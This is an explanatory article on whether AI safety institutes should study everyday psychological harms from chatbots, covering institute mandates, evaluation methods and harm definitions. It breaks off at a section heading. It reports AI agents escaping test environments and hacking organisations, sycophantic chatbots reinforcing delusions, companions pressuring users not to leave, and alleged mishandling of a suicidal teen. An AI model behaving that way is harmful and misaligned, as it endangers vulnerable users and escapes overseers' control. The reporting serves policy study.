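# Should AI safety institutes cover everyday psychological harms?

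## What AI safety institutes are and what they can do

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, usually without power to regulate them. The United Kingdom and the United States created the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia have since followed. Governments wanted these institutes mainly to examine the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, for dangers such as help with weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control. Ordinary chatbot use can also harm people. Some users come to depend on a chatbot for comfort, while others have their delusions reinforced or are manipulated. Researchers and officials disagree about whether the institutes should study these everyday psychological harms, and how much effort they should devote to them.

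### From Bletchley Park to an international network

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 at the first international AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute (here "the UK institute", now officially the AI Security Institute, or AISI) took over from a temporary Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named Google DeepMind, the United States and Singapore among the institute's partners. The United States placed its own institute (here "the US centre", since renamed twice) inside NIST, the federal standards agency.

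The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave three reasons for creating the institute. Companies were testing their own models without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that touch national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers would also struggle to regulate a technology they understood less well than its makers did. The need for secret knowledge matters little for research on chatbots and loneliness, which a university psychologist can do without a security clearance. The need for outside verification applies to both security risks and psychological harms, because a company has as much reason to play down its product's effect on users as its usefulness to an attacker.

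At a second summit, in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared on 21 May 2024 that they wanted an international network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) is not binding, but it lists steps they could take together, including sharing information about models, building tests jointly and monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. The network began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Kenya joined without having signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy signed but are not members. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts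 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network mostly does routine technical work. Members run joint tests and compare methods. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* covers one exercise on testing models in different languages and another on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out points of agreement that the members published in early 2026. Under these, evaluators should fix the purpose of a test before running it, report methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. A first guidance document, written for outside evaluators, followed in July 2026. As the title of the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*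 (2026) indicates, it deals with automated tests, which score a model's answers without direct human judgement. Evaluators do not observe users in these tests, so the network's most developed shared method cannot measure harm to a person.

The network has no authority over its members, who do not all want the same things from it. NIST (2026) wrote that the US centre would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

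### What an institute can and cannot do

The main work of an AI safety institute is testing models. Companies give the institute's staff access to a model before its release, and the staff test what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. The UK and US institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 the following month, according to the UK AISI's list of publications. Testing is easier to arrange after a release, and anyone can download an open model's weights and test it without the company's permission. The UK institute has compared the cyber skills of Chinese open models with those of closed models. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written parliamentary answer from the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

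Institutes can also publish tools and research. The UK institute has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and in December 2025 its researchers published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*. Institutes can fund outside research too. The UK institute offered grants of up to £200,000 in 2024 and announced 20 awards the following spring. Institutes also advise ministers. Narayan described the UK institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions, and added that the UK wants most AI systems regulated at the point of use. Under that model, an institute that found a chatbot harming its users would pass the finding on for someone else to act on.

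The UK institute's powers were limited from the start. The government wrote in 2023 that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies would share information voluntarily, and they have done so to a considerable extent. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported voluntary work with the UK and US bodies in October 2025, and that developers had given deep access to their systems. But because access is voluntary, companies can choose what to give access to. In the spring of 2024, the press reported that many AI companies were still keeping their most advanced models from government testers until after release.

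In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group on data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator with the power to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when harm appears. It said the UK institute had world-class technical capacity but criticised the lack of any link between its findings and regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Narayan defended the voluntary system the following month but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

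The EU AI Office is the exception. It belongs to the European Commission, represents the EU in the network and enforces part of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists the powers the Office has had since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or order it off the market. The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

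The AI Office calls technical dialogues with companies its tool of first choice. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January, though the Commission said it was still assessing the replies. Those cases concern security, but the law also covers other harms. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists "harmful manipulation" alongside weapons and loss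 of control among the large-scale risks that makers of the most advanced models must address. Nobody has yet tested how much everyday harm that phrase covers.

### Five ways to measure influence on people

A body that took on everyday harms would need a way to measure them, and the tools for doing so differ greatly in cost and in what they reveal. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the UK institute's research, Gausen sorts these tools into five groups by increasing complexity and expense. Gausen defines influence as an AI system convincing people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. This is hard to measure because it requires comparing what happened to a person who used the system with what would have happened to the same person without it, and nobody can observe both.

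Refusal benchmarks are the cheapest tests to run. Testers write a fixed set of requests that a model should refuse, such as drafting messages to frighten an elderly relative into handing over savings, and count how often it complies. They can run the whole set automatically on every new model, often using a second language model to score the responses. These benchmarks clearly measure whether a model will help a user who openly asks for help manipulating someone. They reveal little about emotional dependence, which seldom starts with a request the model should refuse and may start with a lonely person asking a chatbot for company.

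Automated conversations come closer to ordinary use than single questions do. One model plays a user and the model under test replies for many turns, while a scorer looks for behaviour such as flattery or discouraging the user from seeing friends. This lets testers detect behaviour that appears only late in a conversation. But a simulated user has no friendships or sleep to disrupt, so these tests can't show how the behaviour would affect a real person's life. Gausen points out that influence depends on who the user is, how long the exposure lasts and the setting, and that automated tests capture mainly the model's side of this. An argument that looks persuasive in a transcript may not persuade anyone. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* similarly calls for tests that reflect real user interactions and the particular setting in which people will use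 a system.

In expert red teaming, people who know the subject try to make the model misbehave. A psychiatrist might write as a patient developing psychosis and see whether the model goes along with the delusion. Skilled testers find failures that no one thought to write a test for, so the method is useful for finding out how badly a model can behave. It doesn't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use, because the testers are deliberately trying to cause them. It also doesn't show whether the model's behaviour makes users ill, because the psychiatrist is only playing a patient.

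Usage data, such as logs of conversations after a chatbot's release, lets analysts see how many real users turn to it for comfort, how often they come back and what they tell it. In 2023, the UK government expected tests of societal impact to draw partly on usage data and incident reports. But companies hold the logs, so an institute without legal powers depends on their goodwill even more for this data than for testing a model. Patterns in the logs also do not establish cause. If the heaviest users are also the loneliest, the chatbot may have isolated them, or they may have come to it because they were already alone.

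Randomised controlled trials test whether an AI system causes changes in the people who use it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to different versions of a system or to none, and measure their mood, beliefs or habits before and after. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the system. The comparison group represents the "otherwise" in Gausen's definition. In one of the UK institute's trials, 3,500 people talked with AI systems over a month. The researchers altered the models internally, using a technique called steering vectors, so that some encouraged a social bond with the user more strongly than others. This let them trace changes in the participants to that one trait. Another of the institute's studies, on persuasion, involved 77,000 people. Gausen's team regards trials as the gold standard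 for measuring effects on behaviour and psychology.

These trials still have blind spots, and the worst is for rare, severe harms. Suppose a chatbot tips one user in 10,000 into a psychiatric crisis. A product with 100 million users would then cause 10,000 crises, yet a trial with 3,500 participants would most likely see none. Even if the trial found no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,200, at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers also cannot ethically expose people in a fragile state to a system they suspect of making them worse, so the users of most concern are likely to be missing. A month is also short compared with a habit that lasts years. For rare crises, usage data and incident reports may remain the better source, although they are weak evidence of cause.

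Benchmarks and trials therefore depend on each other. An institute cannot run a month-long trial on every new model, but it can run a benchmark on each one. The benchmark score is evidence about users' health only if a trial has already shown that the behaviour it counts harms people.

### The dispute in two questions

One question is whether everyday psychological harms belong in an institute's remit, meaning the issues it has the authority to work on or is expected to work on. In 2023 the UK government put psychological impacts on its list of things to evaluate. But ministers have since stressed security, and a founding document does not settle what an institute should do now.

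The other question is what share of effort these harms deserve, if any. In early 2026, the network's members named setting priorities as an open problem, because evaluators have limited money, people and time. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute has proposed starting with what decision a test would inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. The two questions are separate, since someone can think that emotional dependence on chatbots is a proper subject for an AI safety institute and still think it should get two researchers out of a hundred.

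## What counts as an everyday psychological harm

An everyday psychological harm is damage to a person's mental health, relationships or control over their own beliefs that arises from ordinary use of an AI system. "Everyday" describes the use, so the harm itself can be severe. A lonely person who asks a chatbot for company is using it in an ordinary way, even if the conversations lead to a death. The definition excludes passing changes of mood and harms that users tell a chatbot about but that it did not cause, such as cruelty by an employer.

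### Five forms of the harm

*From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024), an early classification based on users' own accounts, covered effects ranging from over-reliance on AI to withdrawal from other people. Later research makes it possible to separate five forms of harm, though one person may suffer several.

Emotional dependence is reliance on an AI system for comfort or company that a person finds hard to reduce and that leaves them worse off in some way. Heavy use alone does not qualify. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish reliance, which may be harmless, from overreliance, which is compulsive, crowds out other support or weakens the user's independence. They define harm separately, as what happens to the user as a result. They studied 114 transcripts that 110 adults donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Signs of overreliance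 appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts and visible harm in 10.5%, so the signs are a poor substitute for evidence of harm.

Both figures need careful interpretation. The most common sign was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which companion apps encourage, while compulsive return to the app appeared once. The annotators also counted anger at the chatbot as a harm. Among the 63 users whose records had usable dates, half had histories spanning no more than a few hours, too short for dependence to develop.

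A chatbot reinforces a delusion when it agrees with, or builds on, a false belief that the user holds too firmly for evidence to change. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with or flattering a user ahead of accuracy. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. The researchers use the term "AI delusions" instead of the more popular "AI psychosis" because a delusion is a symptom and psychosis is a diagnosis. They chose only logs that contained delusional thinking, so their study can describe how such conversations go, but not how often they happen or whether the chatbot started the delusion.

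In a mishandled crisis, a user is in danger and the chatbot misses the signs, goes along with the plan or carries on chatting. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) turned 18 documented cases, including suicides, psychotic episodes and homicides, into 2,160 scenarios. Four models replied to simulated users whose condition worsened from stage to stage, and another language model rated 37% of the scored replies as making harm more likely. The rating model was given a description of each scenario but not the earlier conversation, which is an awkward choice for a study meant to capture failures that build up over many turns.

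Displacement occurs when a chatbot takes the place of human relationships and the person is worse off for it. It is hard to detect in transcripts, which don't show the friends a user has stopped calling. Nguyen and colleagues found only one clear instance. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) suggest that, beyond losing time with others, someone used to a companion that never disagrees may lose patience with people who do, although disagreement and reconciliation are part of human relationships. This may also harm a spouse or friend who has never used the system. Studies they review found that sycophantic chatbots left users more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to mend it.

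Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. It can happen without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that training models on human feedback may reward them for manipulating the people who give it. A designer can also build manipulation in, for instance by having an AI companion say it is lonely whenever the user tries to leave. Manipulation is a way of causing harm, whereas the other four forms are injuries or failures of care. It can make a person ill, or leave them healthy but convinced of something they would have rejected had they understood how the system was influencing them. The definition covers this second outcome because it includes control over one's own beliefs.

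### Neighbouring harms

Everyday psychological harms differ from fraud, sexual abuse material, biased treatment and organised political persuasion in how the harm comes about. Distress alone cannot distinguish them, because all of these other harms can cause severe distress.

A fraudster uses AI against a victim who may never have used a chatbot, and the main loss is money. The victim of sexual abuse material is the person in the images, and the offence is making or sharing them, whatever the viewer feels. Biased treatment usually comes from an organisation's decision, such as a refused loan or a wrongful arrest, and the remedy is a fair decision. Each of these already has its own laws and specialist investigators, which is a practical reason to keep them separate from harm that arises from a person's own conversations with a product.

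Political persuasion is harder to separate, because a campaign and an ordinary chatbot can use the same arguments on the same person. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about social media with biased suggestions from an AI. The writers' opinions shifted by 13 percentage points towards the suggested view, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. This would be organised persuasion if a political party had planted the suggestions, but if the slant came unintentionally from the model's training, the writers would have lost some control over their beliefs through ordinary use of a writing aid. A test of the model could give the same result in both cases, so an investigator would have to find out whether anyone introduced the slant deliberately, and who.

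### Distress as the dividing line

Engineers who work on aircraft or nuclear plants have long defined a safe system as one whose risk of physical harm is acceptably low. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, would add only psychological harm to that definition, leaving out systemic harms such as entrenched discrimination or the weakening of democracy.

Their main reason is practical. A safety engineer identifies a hazard, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. Systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and economics, so an engineer can't find them by examining a model's outputs. The researchers also worry that a concept of safety that includes every social ill would become meaningless. They consider psychological harm more manageable because psychologists already have tools for assessing it and lawmakers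 have accepted it as a ground for regulating social media. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological".

Fearnley and colleagues count any emotional or mental suffering as psychological harm, from brief frustration to a new mental illness. The engineer must still decide whether the risk is acceptable, so an irritating chatbot isn't necessarily unsafe. Fearnley and colleagues illustrate the method with a diagram of abusive chatbot output. The abusive message is in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and safeguards in between.

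An abusive message is a convenient example because it is a single event that anyone can recognise. Emotional dependence, however, develops over months, varies with the user's circumstances and may involve no single reply that anyone would call wrong. Much the same difficulties led the researchers to exclude systemic harms. Yet they count the suffering of people whom faulty systems have wrongly accused of debt or led police to arrest, and by that reasoning much of the biased treatment they exclude would also be psychological harm. Distress is also an unreliable guide to delusions, since a man who believes that he and his chatbot have overturned physics may be happier than he has been in years.

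### Harm the user does not notice

Ifländer and colleagues define an affective harm as an effect on someone's emotional life that sets back their wellbeing, undermines their emotional autonomy, or impairs their ability to manage their feelings or act as themselves. Such an effect counts "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual", which is their answer to the case of the happy man. They argue that emotions guide attention, so people notice what they care about. A system that gradually changes what someone cares about therefore also changes what they notice, and they may be unable to see what they have lost. For this reason, researchers cannot rely only on what users say about themselves at the time.

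They sort these harms into three types. The first is self-alienation, in which a person's emotional responses come to reflect the system's influence more than their own history and values. The other two are damage to relationships and bias in how systems read the emotions of different social groups. They apply the scheme to chatbots, to software that infers emotions from faces or voices, and to the recommendation systems that choose what people see on social media.

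An AI safety institute that adopted the whole scheme would be taking on much of social media regulation and part of discrimination law. It would also face a more basic problem: if a person's contentment does not count as evidence against harm, some other evidence must be able to. Friends, novels and therapists also change what people care about, and most people are glad of such changes. Ifländer and colleagues acknowledge that the field still needs ways to measure dependency and the erosion of autonomy. Until it has them, their definition does not let an investigator tell a person whom a chatbot has damaged from one who has simply changed.

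### Scoring the model instead of the user

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) focus on a chatbot's replies rather than trying to measure injury to users. They reason that psychological harm depends on the user's circumstances and may emerge only over many conversations, so a company monitoring its chatbot cannot observe it directly. The developer can, however, read the chatbot's replies and change them.

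The system looks for eight behaviours in a model's replies. In four of them, the model claims to have a human trait (consciousness, a life history, a body or emotions). In the others, it tells users that it needs their company, presents itself as better than human relationships, promises always to agree with the user, or helps to invade someone else's privacy. A classifier that needs little compute screens every reply, and a language model then checks the ones the classifier picks out. On replies that a person had labelled, about 86% of the system's flags were correct, and it caught 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours.

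The flags do seem to detect something real. The system flagged 1.5% of replies in a broad sample of chatbot conversations, but 14.9% in conversations from the people whose delusions Moore and colleagues studied. The flags also came in runs. After a chatbot told a user that it needed their company, its next reply was about seven times as likely as an average reply to say the same.

No one has yet shown that a high score predicts harm to users, and Akpinar and colleagues say testing this is the most important work left to do. They also chose the behaviours partly because a single reply is enough to detect them, which leaves large gaps. If a user hinted at suicide and the chatbot cheerfully changed the subject, its reply would show none of the eight behaviours. The method can also flag harmless replies. In conversations from Replika, the language model working alone flagged 26.7% of replies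 for claiming a body, apparently in large part because the companion was narrating gestures in a role-play.

### Beside weapons and loss of control

Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and the UK institute provides part of its secretariat. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues group risks by how they arise, not by severity, so some everyday harms appear near catastrophic ones. Manipulation is listed under malicious use, along with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Systemic risks include job losses and threats to human autonomy, and the main discussion of companion apps and emotional dependence is under autonomy. Loss of control is in a third category, malfunctions. Scams and sexual images made without consent have their own heading, on criminal activity.

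The editors narrowed the 2026 assessment to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but gave risks to human autonomy their own section. So an international panel advising on frontier AI counted dependence on chatbots among the risks it covered. The assessment does not rank those risks, and including dependence does not mean the panel thought it as important as a biological attack. The assessment also recommends no policy and reports no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness.

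Researchers also use the word "systemic" in different ways. Fearnley and colleagues use "systemic harm" to mean damage to social structures, which they contrast with psychological harm. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" to mean a risk that results from the wide use of capable AI, and they include emotional dependence as an example. If a minister told an institute to leave systemic harms alone, the instruction would therefore exclude chatbot dependence only in the second sense. The classification also splits everyday harms across categories. A companion app that fosters dependence to hold its users' attention appears under both malicious use and autonomy, although its makers may have intended no harm.

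### Four hard cases

The dangers that AI safety institutes were set up to study tend to have three features: someone intends harm, a more capable model makes the harm worse, and an investigator can confirm the harm without asking victims how they feel. A terrorist's use of AI to design a weapon has all three. Everyday psychological harms often lack at least one.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had cut him off from his family and become his "suicide coach" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg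 Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* accuses the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. If there is a wrongdoer here, it is a careless manufacturer, not an attacker. Greater capability might have helped the model recognise danger, though recognition may not have been the problem. Fortune (2025) reported the family's allegation that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but had not ended them.

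A death can be proved without a complaint from the user, and the chat log survives, but nobody can tell from the log whether the boy would have lived without the chatbot. The case meets the definition if the conversations contributed to his death, and it would also meet the engineers' old definition of physical harm. Courts are likely to face the question of causation repeatedly. Tech Justice Law, a legal group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

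**A scam run through a companion app.** A criminal could offer an AI companion, wait for users to grow attached, and then have the companion beg for money to meet an invented emergency. This case has an obvious wrongdoer. Capability matters, because a more convincing model could keep up the pretence with thousands of people at once. The losses would show up in bank records even if the victims were too ashamed to report them or still believed in the companion.

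The theft is fraud, and belongs with the scams that Bengio and colleagues list under criminal activity. But the victims were using the app in an ordinary way, so the definition has to consider the operator's conduct as well as the user's. It should count use as ordinary only when the provider is honestly offering the product it appears to offer. A lawful company whose companion pleads with users not to cancel their subscriptions is exploiting their attachment without stealing from them, which is manipulation by a designer and falls within the definition. The two companions might send almost identical messages, and a detector like Microsoft's could flag both, so telling them apart would require investigating the business behind the app.

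People can grieve when an update or a shutdown takes away their AI companion. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which classifies harms drawn from social media comments, lists grief over a lost or altered companion separately from dependence and from severe mental health crises.

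Users can be harmed without anyone doing wrong. A company may run out of money or change an AI companion to make it safer, and Ifländer and colleagues include safety measures among the changes that leave users grieving. The harm also has little to do with how capable the AI is. They describe an experiment, built around a policy change at Replika, in which users saw the altered companion as a different being and mourned the old one, so a more capable replacement would not necessarily console them.

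This harm is also hard to detect unless users report it, because the conversations end when the companion is shut down, leaving no replies to scan for bad behaviour. Grief is a normal response to loss, so it counts as damage only when it turns into something like lasting depression or insomnia. The case still matters for regulation, because an order to make companions less affectionate, intended to prevent dependence, could hurt the most dependent users as soon as it took effect.

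Whether a contented heavy user of an AI companion is being harmed depends on the definition of harm. Take someone who talks to a companion for four hours every evening, enjoys it and reports no harm. Nobody has obviously wronged this person. A more capable model might make the evenings more absorbing, but that would also make it a better product. There is no harm here if harm means distress, but there may be a good deal under the definition that Ifländer and colleagues use.

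Questionnaires do not settle whether someone is dependent on AI. Researchers often measure dependence by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I feel this AI plays an indispensable role in my emotional life" (*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, 2026), but a happily married person might say the same of a spouse. People may also fail to recognise their own dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults on average disagreed with the statements that existing scales use to detect dependence on AI. Their answers alone can't show whether they were free of dependence or unaware of it.

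Emotional dependence requires some harm to the user, such as failed attempts to cut down, lost contact with friends, missed work, or complaints from a partner, even if the user never complains. Without such harm, it is more accurate to say that the user is exposed to a risk. An institute could follow these users for a year or two to learn how many come to harm, without first deciding that their use is a problem.

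## What the institutes' mandates include and leave out

No government in the international network has explicitly told its institute to ignore everyday psychological harms. The UK named these harms when it founded its institute, and the institute's researchers still list some of them. The United States defined its institute's scope too narrowly to include them, but did not mention them. Most other governments have published only short descriptions of what their institutes are for.

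### The UK institute from 2023 to the renaming

In the November 2023 paper that introduced its AI Safety Institute, the UK government listed four areas for early evaluations, without ranking them. It put psychological impacts under "societal impacts", together with privacy, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs, discrimination, and effects on democracy. The other areas were abilities that attackers could misuse, the security of AI systems themselves, and loss of control.

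Persuasion appeared twice, as a societal impact and as a "dual-use" capability in the same list as weapons acquisition and large-scale disinformation campaigns. Researchers could therefore study it either as a side effect of ordinary use or as a tool for an attacker.

The government worded the paper broadly enough to cover much of what later became contentious. It gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its list of possible projects included ways of measuring "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of integrating AI into society", a description that fits emotional dependence fairly well. It also suggested that the institute might help set up a process for the public to report harms from AI systems already in use. But it wanted the institute to concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or did not do, which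 is a reason for the institute not to take on much of the work on chatbots and loneliness.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained the change to Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that the team focused on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech", or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. Kyle (2025) wrote more bluntly in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that day that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

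Kyle mentioned psychological harm in neither document, so it is unclear whether he meant to exclude it. He named the subjects the institute would not focus on and said where else his department dealt with them, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. If he had meant to exclude psychological harm too, he might have been expected to say where else it would be handled. But he made security the test, and a person who can't stop talking to a chatbot is not obviously a security problem. Kyle did use "security" broadly enough to include fraud and child abuse, which are crimes against ordinary people, though his examples all involve an offender and emotional dependence often does not.

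Kyle gave several reasons for the change. He said that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the UK could not take the economic opportunities of AI without dealing with its risks. He also thought the public expected a body like this one to work on security. Observers outside government took the new name as a sign that the institute would not address ethical questions such as algorithmic bias.

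The case for narrowing the remit is fairly strong for bias, because a small body should not repeat work that other officials already do. It is weaker for psychological harm, because Kyle pointed to no other programme that covers it. He also claimed that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, in which the previous government promised evaluations of biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

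### The 2025 research agenda

Three months after the renaming, the institute's researchers published their own account of their priorities. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* has six risk domains:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific skills that could also help someone make a weapon
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, which covers loss of control
- societal resilience
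- human influence

Everyday psychological harms fall mostly under the work of the human influence team. The team studies deliberate persuasion and deception, influence too subtle for people to notice, and "para-social relationships", the one-sided emotional bonds that users form with AI systems. It planned to measure the effects of relationship-seeking models, which encourage users to treat them as social partners, and to find out whether people who ask AI for advice about their health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off.

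These two plans rest on different ideas of why the harm matters. The researchers define para-social bonds as leaving people open to social or emotional manipulation, and they worry more broadly that manipulation at scale could cause social instability. On that account, a bond matters because someone could exploit it, and a lonely man who withdraws from his friends but is never manipulated would be of little interest. The study of advice concerns only the user's wellbeing, which makes it the clearest evidence that the institute's researchers consider everyday psychological harm part of their job for its own sake.

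The institute's work on societal resilience, a new activity for 2025, includes "widespread human overreliance on AI systems". The institute lists this next to unstable markets and threats to critical infrastructure, so it seems to be concerned about a society that can't function when its AI fails. The team also concentrates on sectors where people encounter AI in ways they can't control or consent to. Companion apps may fall outside this focus because users choose to download them, though a user who has become dependent may have little control left.

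The agenda is a less secure basis for this work than a law or even a ministerial statement. The institute describes it as a snapshot and expects the list of domains to change. The institute's summary of the "most serious emerging risks" lists cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, but not human influence or societal resilience.

### Emotional dependence and the institute's three factors

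The institute says it weighs three factors when choosing what to study, but it does not require a risk to satisfy all of them. It looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. It favours risks that the most advanced AI capabilities particularly worsen. It also considers whether a government-backed research organisation is the best body to deliver the solutions.

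**Severe and widespread harm, or a threat to national security.** Emotional use of AI is widespread. In the institute's survey of 2,028 people, matched to the UK census, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, equivalent to about two million UK adults. But the survey did not measure how many of these people were dependent or had come to harm. The most severe cases, such as the deaths behind the American lawsuits, are few as far as anyone knows, and the most common effects are probably mild. Emotional dependence satisfies this factor if rare severe outcomes and common mild ones can count together as a single risk. A large cyber-attack on hospitals would satisfy it without combining different outcomes, because the harm would be both severe and widespread.

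The institute writes "severe and widespread harm *or* pose threats to national security" in its list of factors, but uses "*and*" instead of "*or*" where it introduces the six domains. Emotional dependence has a fair claim to be covered under the first wording, but would fail under the second unless someone showed that a hostile state could exploit people's attachment to their chatbots. The difference may just be careless drafting, but an official who wanted to end the work could rely on the stricter sentence.

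The hardest factor for emotional dependence to satisfy is that advanced capabilities make the risk worse. People grew attached to Replika when it ran on models far weaker than today's. Design choices, such as making a companion remember birthdays and complain when the user leaves, may matter more than general ability. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a similar pattern in political persuasion. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference than size, and small open models with that training could rival much larger ones.

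Better models could plausibly still increase dependence, since a companion with a natural voice, a long memory and a good sense of the user's mood might be harder to give up than a clumsy one. The institute has not shown this. Its December report plots persuasive power against the computing used to train each model. For emotional dependence, it reports how many people use AI and how users react when a service goes down, but does not compare weaker and stronger models.

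Whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver solutions to everyday psychological harms depends on which remedy works, and nobody knows that yet. The institute's early access to models gives it an advantage over a university, and developers already listen to its advice on safeguards. If the solution is to train models to be less clingy, the institute is well placed to find out how and tell the companies. If the solution is an age limit, a warning label or better mental health care, other public bodies will have to deliver it.

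The case for covering emotional dependence is reasonable on the first factor, weak on the second and uncertain on the third. An institute could put it on the agenda, as this one did, or drop it at the next revision without changing its criteria.

### Why the December 2025 report left out jobs and the environment

In the Trends Report, the institute said it studies those effects of AI on society that closely follow advances in what models can do. It set aside economic and environmental effects as "more diffuse". It therefore covered political persuasion, emotional dependence and the use of AI agents in critical infrastructure. Techworld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* reported that the institute had not assessed short-term unemployment from AI replacing workers, or the environmental impact of the computing that advanced models need.

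The reason is clearer for the environment than for jobs. A data centre's water use depends on cooling and location, and a test of a model's abilities measures neither. But whether AI can replace a clerk depends directly on what AI can do, and the institute's research agenda had included threats to economic stability from labour market changes. A better explanation for jobs might be that employment also depends on wages, management and demand, which economists elsewhere in government already study.

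The same reasoning could easily have excluded emotional dependence, which also depends on things outside the model, such as loneliness, app design and the supply of therapists, and has no proven link to capability. In 2023 the UK government wanted the institute to develop ways of measuring diffuse effects. Two years later the institute cited diffuseness as a reason to leave some effects out, but it kept emotional dependence, which is also spread over many people and hard to attribute in any single case. It explained its interest by citing the growing number of people who turn to AI for support and recent high-profile cases of harm.

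### The institute's move to the centre of government

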